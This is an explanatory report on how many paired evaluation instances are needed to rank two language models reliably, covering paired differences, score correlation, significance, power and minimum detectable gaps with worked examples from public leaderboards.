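# How many evaluation instances it takes to rank two models scored on the same instances

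## What it means to rank two models reliably

People usually compare two language models (programs that generate text in reply to a prompt) by running both on the same test items, marking every answer and seeing which model has the higher average. Developers use this method to check whether a new version improves on the old one, companies use it to choose a product, and public leaderboards rank hundreds of models this way. If model A gets 65% of the items right and model B gets 60%, is A the better model?

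How reliably scores of 65% and 60% rank two models depends mostly on the number of test items. With 20 items, the models got 13 and 12 right, and one lucky item could account for the whole difference. With 10,000 items, they got 6,500 and 6,000 right, and luck is no longer a serious explanation. Many real test sets fall between these sizes, and judging the difference then takes some calculation.

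Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, audited 628 research papers and found that only 46–67% of them reported uncertainty of any kind. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that for 11 of them, the test set was too small to show which model was better by the usual statistical standard.

### Instances, scores and paired differences

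An *instance* is one test item on which both models get a score: a question, a programming task, a prompt. The *per-instance score* is either right/wrong, written 1 or 0, or a grade such as 0.7 from a marker who gives partial credit. A model's result is the average of its per-instance scores. Here are invented scores for ten instances:

| Instance | A | B | Paired difference (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
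| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.1 |

A averages 0.7 and B 0.6, so the observed gap is 10 percentage points. The last column holds the *paired difference*, A's score minus B's on the same instance. The average of these differences always equals the gap between the two averages. The models scored the same on seven of the ten instances, so their order depends entirely on instances 3, 6 and 8, each of which only one model got right (statisticians call such instances discordant). A got two of these right and B got one. If instance 8 were replaced with one that only B can solve, the totals would be 6 for A and 7 for B, and the order would reverse.

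Pairing requires that both models be scored on the same instances. Wang (2025) illustrates this with exams in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. If B scored 60% on last year's exam and A scored 50% on this year's, B's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, that explanation is ruled out, and the ten-point gap is stronger evidence that B is better. How much stronger depends on how correlated the two models' scores are across instances.

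### The test set as a sample

A company that tests two models on 500 programming tasks usually wants to know how they will perform on the tasks its staff will bring next year. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) models this by treating the test questions as random draws from a much larger population that nobody sees in full. Each model has a true average score over that population, and the true gap, δ, is the difference between the two averages. The gap observed on the test is an estimate of δ. Anthropic's plain-language companion piece, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), calls the population the "question universe" and the source of error the "luck of the draw".

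This luck affects scores even when a model always gives the same answer to the same question. In Wang's example, two such models, A and B, get 50 and 52 of 100 true/false questions right. If A can answer half the questions in the population, it will get about 50 right on a random 100, give or take 5, depending only on which questions are drawn. B's two-question lead is well within that variation.

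The random draw is an idealisation, because test authors mostly write their questions or collect what they can find. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) warn in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that such sampling assumptions are easy to state but difficult to satisfy or verify. If the instances differ systematically from the tasks that matter, adding more instances chosen the same way reduces the error due to chance but not the bias due to the choice of instances.

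Sometimes an evaluator cares only about a specific set of questions, not a larger population of them. Wang's examples are a driving theory test with a published list of questions and particular open problems such as P versus NP. Kotawala points out that the gap between two models on exactly those items is then a fixed quantity, so evaluators don't need a hypothesis test. If a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, that variation is the only noise the evaluator has to measure.

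In its February 2026 *New Report*, NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance across the wider universe of similar questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Both analyses used the same scores, so the claim that one model beats another is incomplete without the type of accuracy. Most comparisons are meant to be about generalized accuracy, and the definitions below assume this.

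### Standard error, confidence interval, false positives and power

If the comparison were repeated many times, each time on a fresh set of instances of the same size from the same population, the observed gap would vary. The *standard error* of the gap is the typical size of that variation (formally, the standard deviation of the observed gap across the repetitions). Quadrupling the number of instances halves it. A single model's score also has a standard error, which for a true accuracy of 65% is about 4.8 points on 100 instances and 0.48 points on 10,000. An evaluator has only one test set, so they estimate the standard error of the gap from the spread of the paired differences within it.

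A 95% *confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed gap to 1.96 above it. If many evaluators built intervals this way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true gap. In a fictional example from Miller, a model named Galleon leads its rival Dreadnought by 2.5 points on MATH (5,000 mathematics problems), but trails by 3.1 points on HumanEval (164 programming problems) and by 2.7 points on MGSM (2,500 school mathematics questions). The intervals for Galleon's lead are +1.2 to +3.8 on MATH, −7.2 to +1.0 on HumanEval and −6.1 to +0.7 on MGSM. The MGSM questions are 250 problems repeated across languages, so they provide less information than their number suggests. Only the MATH interval excludes zero, so the only difference that stands out from the noise favours Galleon, even though Dreadnought scores higher on two of the three benchmarks.

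A significance test gives an evaluator a yes-or-no rule, which is to declare a winner only if the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The *false-positive rate*, α, is the chance of declaring a winner when the true gap is zero, and the 1.96 cut-off sets it at 5%. *Power* is the chance of declaring a winner when the true gap has some stated size. Power depends on that size, so a test set with 80% power for a 5-point gap has only about 20% power for a 2-point gap, other things being equal. The usual settings come from older fields. In clinical trials, they are 5% for α and 80% or 90% for power, according to *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* (Cook, Julious and colleagues, 2018).

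Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, statisticians and methodology teachers, and found persistent errors in interpreting these quantities in every group. Two of the errors matter for rankings. One is to read a significant result at α = 5% as a 95% chance that A is better, but α is a long-run property of the procedure, not of any single result. The other is to read a non-significant result as evidence that the models are equal. As Greenland and colleagues stress, a small study can miss even a large difference.

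### Two meanings of "reliably"

Someone who wants a reliable ranking may only want the better model to come first. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1950s, when the alternatives were grain varieties and drug treatments. This kind of comparison always ends with choosing one alternative, and Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, give its standard measure as the *probability of correct selection*, the chance that the chosen alternative is truly the best.

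Some recent evaluations use this meaning. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) set its sample size with a simulation that defined power as the probability of recovering the right ranking of 24 transcription systems. With 60 blocks of 30 pairwise comparisons each, that probability was 87%. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, applied a similar idea to SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software-engineering tasks and 173 models on its leaderboard. They drew random resamples of the tasks and ranked the models on each. The two models tied for first place ranked first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-placed model in 26.4%.

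In the stricter sense, ranking two models reliably means naming a winner only when there is good evidence. This requires the significance test, so a comparison may end without a winner.

Showing that one model is significantly better takes more instances than ranking the two correctly. The ranking is correct when the observed gap has the right sign, which happens 80% of the time if the true gap is 0.84 standard errors. For significance at α = 5%, the observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors, which happens 80% of the time only if the true gap is about 2.8 standard errors. For the same true gap, the standard error must therefore be 3.3 times smaller, which takes about 11 times as many instances. Ranking the models correctly 95% of the time still takes only about a third of the instances needed for 80% power. A test set large enough for 80% power ranks the better model first in about 99.7%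 of comparisons.

Which meaning to adopt depends on how the ranking will be used. A company choosing between two models with the same price and speed can take the leader, however small the lead, because it has to deploy one of them anyway. A researcher who reports that a new method beats an old one is asking others to build on the claim, so the test is the fairer standard.

### The smallest gap worth detecting

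Neither kind of reliability is possible for every gap. When two models have nearly identical true averages, their observed order is close to random unless the test set is enormous. Hong and colleagues describe a remedy called the "indifference zone", which the statistician Robert Bechhofer introduced in 1954. The user names the smallest difference worth detecting, and the procedure's guarantee holds only when the best alternative leads by more than that. The significance test also needs this smallest difference, because its power is calculated for a stated gap.

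The evaluator should choose the gap to detect before seeing any scores. Kotawala shows that if the evaluator uses the observed gap instead, the ratio of actual to required instances only restates the significance test's result on another scale. The observed gap may also overstate the leader's advantage, because a model can come first partly through luck. Xu and colleagues estimate that the 79.2% score of the two SWE-bench Verified leaders is 0.9 points too high for this reason.

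Statistics cannot determine what difference a comparison should be designed to detect. Cook and colleagues advise trial designers to choose a difference that matters to at least one group with a stake in the result, such as patients or funders, but observe that many seem to choose it for convenience or to fit the research budget. This is understandable, since halving the target difference quadruples the required sample size.

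For a deployment decision, the smallest gap worth detecting can be calculated from costs. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, define the *price of error* as the amount a user would pay to avoid one mistake, and suggest perhaps $1 for an online shop's search engine. Suppose model A costs five cents more per query than model B and is equally fast. Over 100 queries the shop pays $5 extra for A, so A has to make at least five fewer errors to be worth it. The break-even gap is therefore 5 percentage points (extra cost per query divided by price of error). If A's true lead is smaller than that, the shop should buy B. A statistically significant result would show only that the gap is not zero. To be confident that A is worth its extra cost, the shop needs the whole confidence interval to lie above 5 points.

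For a hospital that uses the models for medical notes, Zellinger and Thomson put the price of an error above $100. At $100, the same five cents pays for itself at a gap of 0.05 points. Detecting a gap 100 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many instances, which no hospital will collect. They generally advise using the most powerful model available when mistakes are expensive, and that advice is probably more useful here than a test.

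The shop's 5-point threshold matches the worked example in Kotawala's paper. The rest of this report uses that example, in which A has a true accuracy of 65% and B has 60%, so δ = 0.05, with α = 5% and power 80%. The number of instances needed also depends on how often A and B fail on the same instances, because that affects the noise in the gap.

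## How correlation between scores changes the noise in the gap

The standard error of the gap equals the standard deviation of the paired difference, σ_D, divided by the square root of the number of instances. A larger test set or a smaller σ_D reduces the noise. σ_D depends on how strongly the two models' scores are correlated.

### The variance of a paired difference

Let A and B stand for the two models' scores on one instance, and μ_A and μ_B for their true averages. The paired difference D = A − B has the true average δ = μ_A − μ_B, so on any one instance it departs from its average by

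D − δ = (A − μ_A) − (B − μ_B)

The variance of D is the average square of this departure. Squaring the right-hand side produces (A − μ_A)², (B − μ_B)² and −2(A − μ_A)(B − μ_B). The averages of the first two terms are the variances of the two scores. The average of (A − μ_A)(B − μ_B) is the covariance, which is positive when both models tend to score above their averages on the same instances and below them on the same instances. Hence

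Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so Cov(A, B) = ρσ_Aσ_B. If both scores have the same variance σ², the formula becomes

Var(A − B) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Of the ten invented instances in the previous section, model A got seven right and model B got six. The variance of a right/wrong score is p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy, so Var(A) = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and Var(B) = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Both models were right on five of the instances, so the covariance is 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.08. The variance of the difference is then 0.21 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.29, and the correlation ρ is about 0.36.

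Suppose the evaluator instead gave each model its own random test set of the same size. The luck of one draw would have nothing to do with the luck of the other, so the covariance would be zero and the variance would be 2σ². Using the same instances for both models multiplies this by 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.5 the variance halves, and so does the required number of instances per model, which is proportional to it. (If the two variances differ, the factor is only roughly 1 − ρ, but for accuracies of 65% and 60% it is right to three decimal places.)

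A worked example in Miller gets this factor wrong. Two models have scores with variance 1/12 each and a correlation of 0.5, and the paper puts the variance of the difference at 1/9, one third less than if the scores were uncorrelated. The paper's formula gives 1/12, which is one half less. The sample-size example also starts from 1/9, so it overstates the number of questions needed.

At ρ = 0, pairing does not reduce the noise in the gap, and if ρ is negative, pairing makes the gap noisier than two separate test sets would. For example, on a test that is half mathematics and half law, suppose model A gets 90% of the mathematics and 40% of the law right, and model B gets 35% and 85%. Their averages are 65% and 60%. If the models succeed independently within each subject, ρ is about −0.27 and the variance of the per-question difference is 0.59, against 0.47 for separate sets. When the random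 draw includes extra law questions, A's average falls and B's rises, so the gap varies more. An evaluator who used the formula for separate test sets here would understate the noise and declare a winner too often.

### Why two models' scores rise and fall together

In practice ρ is nearly always positive, because some instances are harder than others for almost every model. Subtracting one model's score from the other's removes this shared effect of difficulty. For example, an instance that both models solve, or both fail, has a paired difference of zero.

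Wang plotted many models' right and wrong answers, with the questions sorted from easiest to hardest, and found that models with similar accuracy also do similarly on individual questions. Wang speculates that this is because developers train their models on similar data with similar methods. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from leading commercial systems to small open ones, and found that every model failed on the same 17 problems.

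Only the part of a score that depends on the question cancels in the difference between two models' scores. If a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, that randomness is independent of the other model's, so it stays in the difference and limits how high ρ can be. Even when Chen compared repeated answers from a single model, their errors had a correlation of 0.80.

### The running example and the ceiling on ρ

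In the running example, Var(A) = 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 and Var(B) = 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, so the variance of the difference is 0.4675 − 0.4673ρ. The table gives this variance for several values of ρ, along with the share of instances that only one model gets right and the standard error of the gap on 500 instances.

| ρ | Variance of the difference | Only one model right | Standard error, 500 instances |
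|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4675 | 47% | 3.1 points |
| 0.3 | 0.327 | 33% | 2.6 points |
| 0.6 | 0.187 | 19% | 1.9 points |
| 0.8 | 0.094 | 10% | 1.4 points |
| 0.90 (ceiling) | 0.0475 | 5% | 1.0 points |

The table stops at 0.90 because two right/wrong scores with different accuracies cannot correlate perfectly. Perfect correlation would require A and B to succeed on exactly the same instances, and then their accuracies would be equal. The greatest possible overlap is for A to solve everything that B solves, plus another 5% of the instances. Both models are then right 60% of the time, the covariance is 0.60 − 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.21, and dividing by the two standard deviations gives ρ ≈ 0.90. In general, if A is the more accurate model,

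ρ_max = √[ p_B(1 − p_A) / ( p_A(1 − p_B) ) ]

Kotawala gives this ceiling in terms of accuracies, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives an equivalent one in terms of error rates. The ceiling falls as the gap widens. Two models at 65% and 64% could reach a correlation of 0.98, but two at 90% and 70% could reach only 0.51, so a planner's assumption of 0.6 would be impossible for the second pair. The correlation also has a floor, about −0.60 for the running example.

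When the correlation between right/wrong scores is as high as it can be, the variance of the difference is always δ − δ², here 0.05 − 0.0025 = 0.0475. This is the smallest variance possible for a 5-point gap, and about a tenth of the variance with separate test sets. With graded scores the variance can be zero, because one model could beat the other by exactly 0.05 on every instance.

### Correlations that researchers have measured

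Anthropic reports that the correlation between frontier models' scores on popular benchmarks is between 0.3 and 0.7. More recent measurements mostly fall in or near that range, but some are well above it.

Kotawala computed ρ for models close to each other on two public leaderboards. These were the seven pairs whose accuracies differed by at most two points on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks openly downloadable models, and the nine pairs of neighbours in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Chen averaged ρ over all pairs of models in a pool, including very unequal ones. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open-weight models whether fixed statements were true and correlated their mistakes on the false ones. The correlation between two models' errors equals the correlation between their right/wrong scores, so the results are comparable.

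| Test | Models | ρ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 9 pairs of neighbours | 0.45 to 0.99 | Kotawala |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v1 | 7 close pairs | 0.46 to 0.81 | Kotawala |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 67, average of pairs | 0.53 | Chen |
| Mix of four easier benchmarks | 15, average of pairs | 0.46 | Chen |
| MMLU-Pro | 15, average of pairs | 0.38 | Chen |
| Competitive programming | 18, average of pairs | 0.27 | Chen |
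| GPQA-Diamond, hard science | 52, average of pairs | 0.25 | Chen |
| True/false statements | 15, average of pairs | 0.25 | Gorbett and colleagues |

The highest correlations are between variants of the same model. The pair at 0.99, CalmeRys-78B-Orpo and calme-2.4-rys-78b, differs on only 52 of the 12,032 questions. Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz, with a correlation of 0.45, differ on 3,134. Having the same developer matters much less. In Chen's mixed set, ρ averaged 0.53 within a developer's family and 0.46 across families, and on MMLU-Pro the two averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

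The correlation between two models' scores depends on the benchmark as well as the models. In Kotawala's data, the correlation between gemma-7b and Llama-3-8B was 0.81 on HellaSwag (choosing the most likely ending to a passage), 0.68 on ARC-Challenge (school science) and 0.59 on Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). A value of ρ measured on one benchmark may therefore not hold on another.

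Chen's averages are probably a little low for anyone comparing close competitors, because the pool mixes strong and weak models, and a difference in accuracy limits how high the correlation can be. On MATH-500, the average correlation was 0.53 across the pool but 0.59 among models of similar accuracy. The programming figure is also based on only 63 problems. For two unrelated models of similar accuracy, a correlation between 0.4 and 0.6 looks typical. In May 2026, Kotawala tested two recent models from different developers, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 1,350 MMLU-Pro questions and found a correlation of 0.48.

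Some published figures for "correlated errors" look much higher because they measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and found an average of 60% on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% on another, where it would give 13%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% for 15 models on legal questions.

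None of these percentages can be used as ρ. A wrong answer scores zero whichever wrong option the model picked, so the gap depends on whether the models fail on the same instances, but not on whether they give the same wrong answer. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) multiply the chance that both models fail, given that at least one does, by the chance that they then give the same wrong answer. Only the first factor affects the noise in the gap.

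A *tetrachoric* correlation can be similarly misleading. It estimates the correlation between two hidden continuous scales assumed to lie behind the right/wrong scores, and it is usually higher than the ordinary correlation. For MATH-500, Chen reports a tetrachoric correlation of 0.78, against 0.53 for the scores themselves. The 0.53 belongs in the variance formula, and using 0.78 instead would understate the variance by more than half.

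### Wang's rule of thumb

Wang measured the variance of the paired difference for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks it is close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's score, where p is the accuracy of one of the models. So the standard error of the gap is about the same as that of either model's accuracy.

The rule amounts to assuming ρ = 0.5. For two models of equal accuracy p, the variance of the difference is 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), which equals p(1 − p) exactly when ρ = 0.5. In the running example, ρ = 0.5 gives a variance of 0.234, close to the 0.2275 that p(1 − p) gives for A alone.

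Wang's proposed explanation is that each question has its own probability u of being answered correctly by a model with overall accuracy p. Two models with that accuracy share the same u but answer independently, so the difference between their scores on that question has variance 2u(1 − u). Wang found that the spread of u across questions roughly follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, a U-shaped curve in which models answer most questions nearly always correctly or nearly always incorrectly. Averaging 2u(1 − u) over this curve gives p(1 − p). Half of the variance in each model's score then comes from the questions, which both models share, and the other half comes from independent randomness in their answers.

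In Kotawala's data on 40 model pairs from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the savings from pairing closely followed the predicted factor of 1/(1 − ρ) on average. Pairing reduced the required number of instances by a median factor of 2.15, which corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.53. The middle half of the pairs had factors from 1.60 to 2.75, or ρ from about 0.38 to 0.64.

The rule is less accurate when the correlation is unusually low or high. Wang notes that when models do little better than guess on multiple-choice tests, the noise is closer to that of independent scores, because one model's lucky guesses are unrelated to the other's. Chen found a correlation of 0.25 on GPQA-Diamond, which makes the variance of the gap 1.5 times what the rule predicts. For two variants of one model with a correlation of 0.9, the variance is only a fifth of the prediction. All of Wang's data are right/wrong scores, so the rule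 may not hold for graded scores.

Wang's rule is still useful for quickly checking a published result. On HumanEval's 164 problems, a model that scores 50% has a standard error of about 4 points. Under this rule, a lead of about 8 points is significant, whereas the formula for separate test sets requires 11. The technical report for Meta's Llama 3 used the separate-set formula, so, as Wang points out, its error bars are wider than necessary for comparing models on the same questions.

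### Estimating ρ before the main run

Anyone planning a comparison has to estimate ρ before collecting the data. The best source is earlier per-instance results for the same models, or their immediate predecessors, on the same benchmark. Several leaderboards publish these, including SWE-bench and the Open LLM Leaderboard. A single file of right/wrong scores is enough to compute ρ for every pair of models in it.

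If no such results exist, the evaluator can run a pilot, in which both models answer a random sample of the instances. The sample has to be random because the first hundred questions in a file may all come from one subject or be unusually easy. The evaluator then counts the instances that both models get right (a), only A gets right (b), only B gets right (c) and neither gets right (d), and computes

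ρ = (ad − bc) / √[ (a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d) ]

This quantity is the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary Pearson correlation applied to two yes/no variables (*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, 2026). For the ten invented instances, the counts are 5, 2, 1 and 2, and the formula gives 8/√504 ≈ 0.36, as before. For graded scores, any spreadsheet's correlation function can calculate the correlation.

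The evaluator should use the pilot to estimate ρ and perhaps rough accuracies, but not the gap. They have already chosen the gap to detect, and a pilot is far too small to estimate the true gap.

A larger pilot gives a more precise estimate of ρ. In Wang's tests, variance estimates from 100 instances had a typical error below 25%, and those from 400 instances below 13%. Suppose the true ρ in the running example is 0.6. A pilot of 100 would contain about 19 instances that only one model gets right, give or take 4, and the estimate of ρ would usually fall between 0.5 and 0.7. A pilot of 400 would narrow that range to about 0.56 to 0.64, while a pilot of ten would provide almost no useful information.

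Without earlier results or a pilot, the planner needs a default ρ, which should err on the low side. If the true ρ is higher than assumed, the evaluation uses more instances than necessary, but if it is lower, the test may miss the gap. For unrelated models, 0.3 is reasonable. It is at the bottom of Anthropic's range but a little above the lowest averages in the table, so 0.25 is safer for hard science questions or programming. Assuming ρ = 0 is safer still, unless the models have opposite strengths. Two versions of one model may have a much higher correlation, but the planner should measure it before relying on it.

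Kotawala tested how much an error in ρ matters by shifting ρ up and down by 0.10 for every leaderboard pair, while keeping it within the possible range. The number of pairs with too small a test set ranged from 9 to 12 of the 40 Open LLM Leaderboard pairs, compared with 11 originally, and from 2 to 4 of the nine MMLU-Pro pairs, compared with 4 originally. Every pair whose classification changed had a gap of 4 points or less.

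The same increase in ρ lowers the variance by a larger fraction when ρ is already high, because the variance is proportional to 1 − ρ. Moving from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers it by a seventh, but moving from 0.81 to 0.91 more than halves it. The second increase occurred for gemma-7b and Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag, and a gap of 0.46 points went from undetectable to detectable. For closely related models, slightly overestimating ρ can make the planned test set half the size it needs to be, so a larger pilot is worth running.

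### When only two averages are available

Published comparisons often give two accuracies and the number of instances, without the per-instance scores. The standard error of each accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/N). Miller's formula for independent results gives the standard error of the gap as √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is correct if the two reports used different random subsets of the questions. If both models answered the same questions, using this formula amounts to setting ρ = 0 and usually overstates the noise.

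A reader can do better by supplying a plausible correlation:

SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ SE_A SE_B)

Suppose a report gives two models' scores on the same 500 instances as 65% and 60%. With ρ = 0, the 5-point gap is 1.6 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance. With ρ = 0.5, it is 2.3 standard errors. The gap becomes significant at about ρ = 0.30, so the reader only has to judge whether the true correlation is likely to be higher. It probably is for two general-purpose models on a mixed benchmark, but it may well not be on a benchmark like GPQA-Diamond.

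Readers can calculate ρ if the report also gives the share of instances that both models got wrong. Gorbett and colleagues write this share as the product of the two error rates plus ρ times the product of the two standard deviations. If the error rates are 35% and 40% and both models fail on 28% of instances, ρ is (0.28 − 0.14)/0.234 ≈ 0.60.

The ceiling on ρ can also show, without any further data, that a lead is not significant. Suppose one model solves two more of HumanEval's 164 problems than another, a lead of 1.2 points. Even if it solved every problem the other solved plus two more, which would give the highest possible correlation, the lead would be only about 1.4 standard errors, so no correlation could make it significant.

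## Calculating the number of instances

Once an evaluator has chosen a gap to detect and estimated σ_D, they can calculate how many instances the comparison needs. The number has to satisfy two conditions, one for the false-positive rate and one for the power.

### From two error conditions to a formula

Suppose the evaluator will declare a winner if the observed gap lies more than some cut-off c from zero. Over repeated test sets, the observed gap roughly follows a normal curve centred on the true gap, with a standard error of σ_D/√N. If the true gap is zero, the chance of passing the cut-off should be α, half of it for wrongly naming A and half for wrongly naming B. This fixes the cut-off:

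c = z_{α/2} × σ_D/√N

Here z_{α/2} is the number of standard errors that a normal variable exceeds with probability α/2, which is 1.96 for α = 5%.

If the true gap is δ, the observed gap should pass the cut-off with probability 1 − β. The centre of the curve therefore has to lie far enough above c that only a share β of the curve falls below it:

δ − c = z_β × σ_D/√N

For 80% power, z_β is 0.84. Adding the two equations removes c, and solving for N gives the required number of instances:

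N* = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² σ_D² / δ²

At the usual two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power, the first factor is (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 7.85, so N* ≈ 7.85 σ_D²/δ². The formula leaves out the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction, which is about one in a million at these settings.

Miller derives the same formula, with extra terms for models that answer each question several times. Miller's formula includes the covariance between the two models' scores, although Kotawala describes it as a formula for unpaired scores.

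In the running example at ρ = 0.3, σ_D² is 0.3273, so N* = 7.849 × 0.3273/0.0025 ≈ 1,028. With that many instances, the standard error of the gap is 1.78 points and the cut-off is 3.5 points. The true gap of 5 points is 1.5 points above the cut-off, or 0.84 standard errors, as the second condition requires.

Kotawala checked the formula on three pairs of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard whose scores differed by 6.3 to 10.1 points. For each pair, Kotawala calculated N*, drew 1,000 random samples of that size from the benchmark and ran a paired test on each. The gap was significant in 80–83% of the samples. With a fifth fewer instances the share fell to 69–72%, and with a fifth more it rose to 88–89%.

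### Required N for typical gaps

The table applies the formula to the running example, in which A has a true accuracy of 65% and B has 60%.

| ρ | N* for 80% power | N* for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,468 | 1,965 |
| 0.3 | 1,028 | 1,376 |
| 0.6 | 588 | 787 |
| 0.8 | 294 | 394 |
| 0.90 (ceiling) | 150 | 200 |

The first row is also the number of instances each model would need if the two had separate test sets. Raising the power from 80% to 90% takes about a third more instances at any correlation, and tightening α from 5% to 1% takes about 50% more.

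The choice of the gap δ matters much more, because N* is inversely proportional to δ². Halving δ from 5 points to 2.5 quadruples N*, to about 4,100 instances at ρ = 0.3.

Wang's rule of thumb requires only a rough accuracy, p, because it replaces σ_D² with p(1 − p). The table gives the results for accuracies of 50% and 90%.

| Gap to detect | N* at 50% accuracy | N* at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
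| 5 points | 785 | 283 |
| 3 points | 2,180 | 785 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 1,770 |
| 1 point | 19,600 | 7,060 |

Since p(1 − p) is largest at p = 50%, the middle column gives enough instances for any accuracy as long as ρ is at least 0.5. Multiplying the number by 2(1 − ρ) adjusts it for values of ρ other than 0.5, and this factor is 1.4 at ρ = 0.3. Even MMLU-Pro, with its 12,032 questions, is too small to detect a one-point gap between two unrelated models that get about half the questions right.

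### The minimum detectable gap

Often the number of instances is fixed, because the evaluator is using an existing benchmark. The same formula, solved for δ, then gives the smallest true gap that the benchmark can detect with the chosen α and power:

δ_min = (z_{α/2} + z_β) × σ_D/√N

The smallest gap that a two-sided test at the 5% level detects with 80% power is 2.80 standard errors. For 500 instances in the running example, that is 8.6 points when the correlation ρ between the two models' scores is 0, 7.2 at 0.3, 5.4 at 0.6 and 3.8 at 0.8. The true gap is 5 points, so of these four cases, 500 instances are enough only when ρ = 0.8.

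An observed gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which is smaller than the minimum detectable gap. With 500 instances and ρ = 0.6, an observed lead of 4 points is significant, although the minimum detectable gap is 5.4 points. If the true gap were 4 points, about half of such comparisons would find no significant difference, and nearly all the rest would show a lead of more than 3.8 points. When a test set is too small to detect the true gap reliably, significant results tend to exaggerate it.

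*PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of how well systems route requests in twelve languages, publishes this calculation for its leaderboard. It has 322 test items and uses a stricter α of 1%. Pairs of the five best fine-tuned systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of the items, so the variance of the difference is about 0.036 and the minimum detectable gap is 3.6 points. The largest gap among the five is 2.8 points, so the benchmark cannot rank them. It still could not at an α of 5%, where the minimum detectable gap would be 3.0 points.

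A typical pair of these systems also could not differ by more than 3.6 points, because only the items on which they disagree contribute to the gap. The pair would reach the threshold only if one system did better on every one of those items. For a single language, which has about 26 items, systems that disagree on a quarter of the items would have to be 34 points apart.

### Why a smaller gap can need fewer instances

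The formula depends on the gap δ only through δ/σ_D, the gap measured in standard deviations of the paired difference. Statisticians call this ratio Cohen's d. A small gap between two very similar models can have a larger d than a bigger gap between two unrelated ones.

Two pairs of neighbours on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard, from Kotawala's data, illustrate this:

| Pair | Gap | ρ | σ_D² | δ/σ_D | N* |
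|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| calme-3.2-78b and calme-3.1-78b | 1.18 points | 0.92 | 0.030 | 0.068 | 1,697 |
| Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz | 1.88 points | 0.45 | 0.260 | 0.037 | 5,787 |

The gap between Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz is 1.6 times the gap between the two calme models, which alone would cut the number of instances needed by a factor of 2.5. But the variance of the difference between Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz is 8.6 times as large, because they disagree on 26% of the questions and the calme models disagree on only 3%. Ranking this pair therefore takes 3.4 times as many instances as ranking the calme models.

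Even two highly correlated models can take many questions to rank if their scores are very close. CalmeRys-78B-Orpo and calme-2.4-rys-78b have a correlation of 0.99 but are only 0.10 points apart, so ranking them would take 34,092 questions.

The gap alone therefore doesn't determine N*. A test set large enough to compare two versions of one model may be far too small to compare that model with a competitor's, even if the gap is the same.

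### Instances needed to put the better model first

An evaluator who only wants the better model to come first has to satisfy one condition instead of two, which is that the observed gap has the right sign. This happens with probability 95% when the true gap is 1.645 standard errors, so

N = (1.645 σ_D/δ)²

Ranking the two models in the running example takes 355 instances at a correlation of ρ = 0.3, compared with 1,028 for a significance test with 80% power. Ranking them takes 506 instances at ρ = 0, 203 at ρ = 0.6 and 102 at ρ = 0.8.

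The idea and the indifference zone both come from the field of ranking and selection. *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations* (Bechhofer, 1954) showed how to calculate the number of observations from a desired probability of a correct ranking and a specified difference between the averages. Milton and Rizvi note that testing whether all the alternatives are equal is often inadequate for an experimenter who wants to find the best one.

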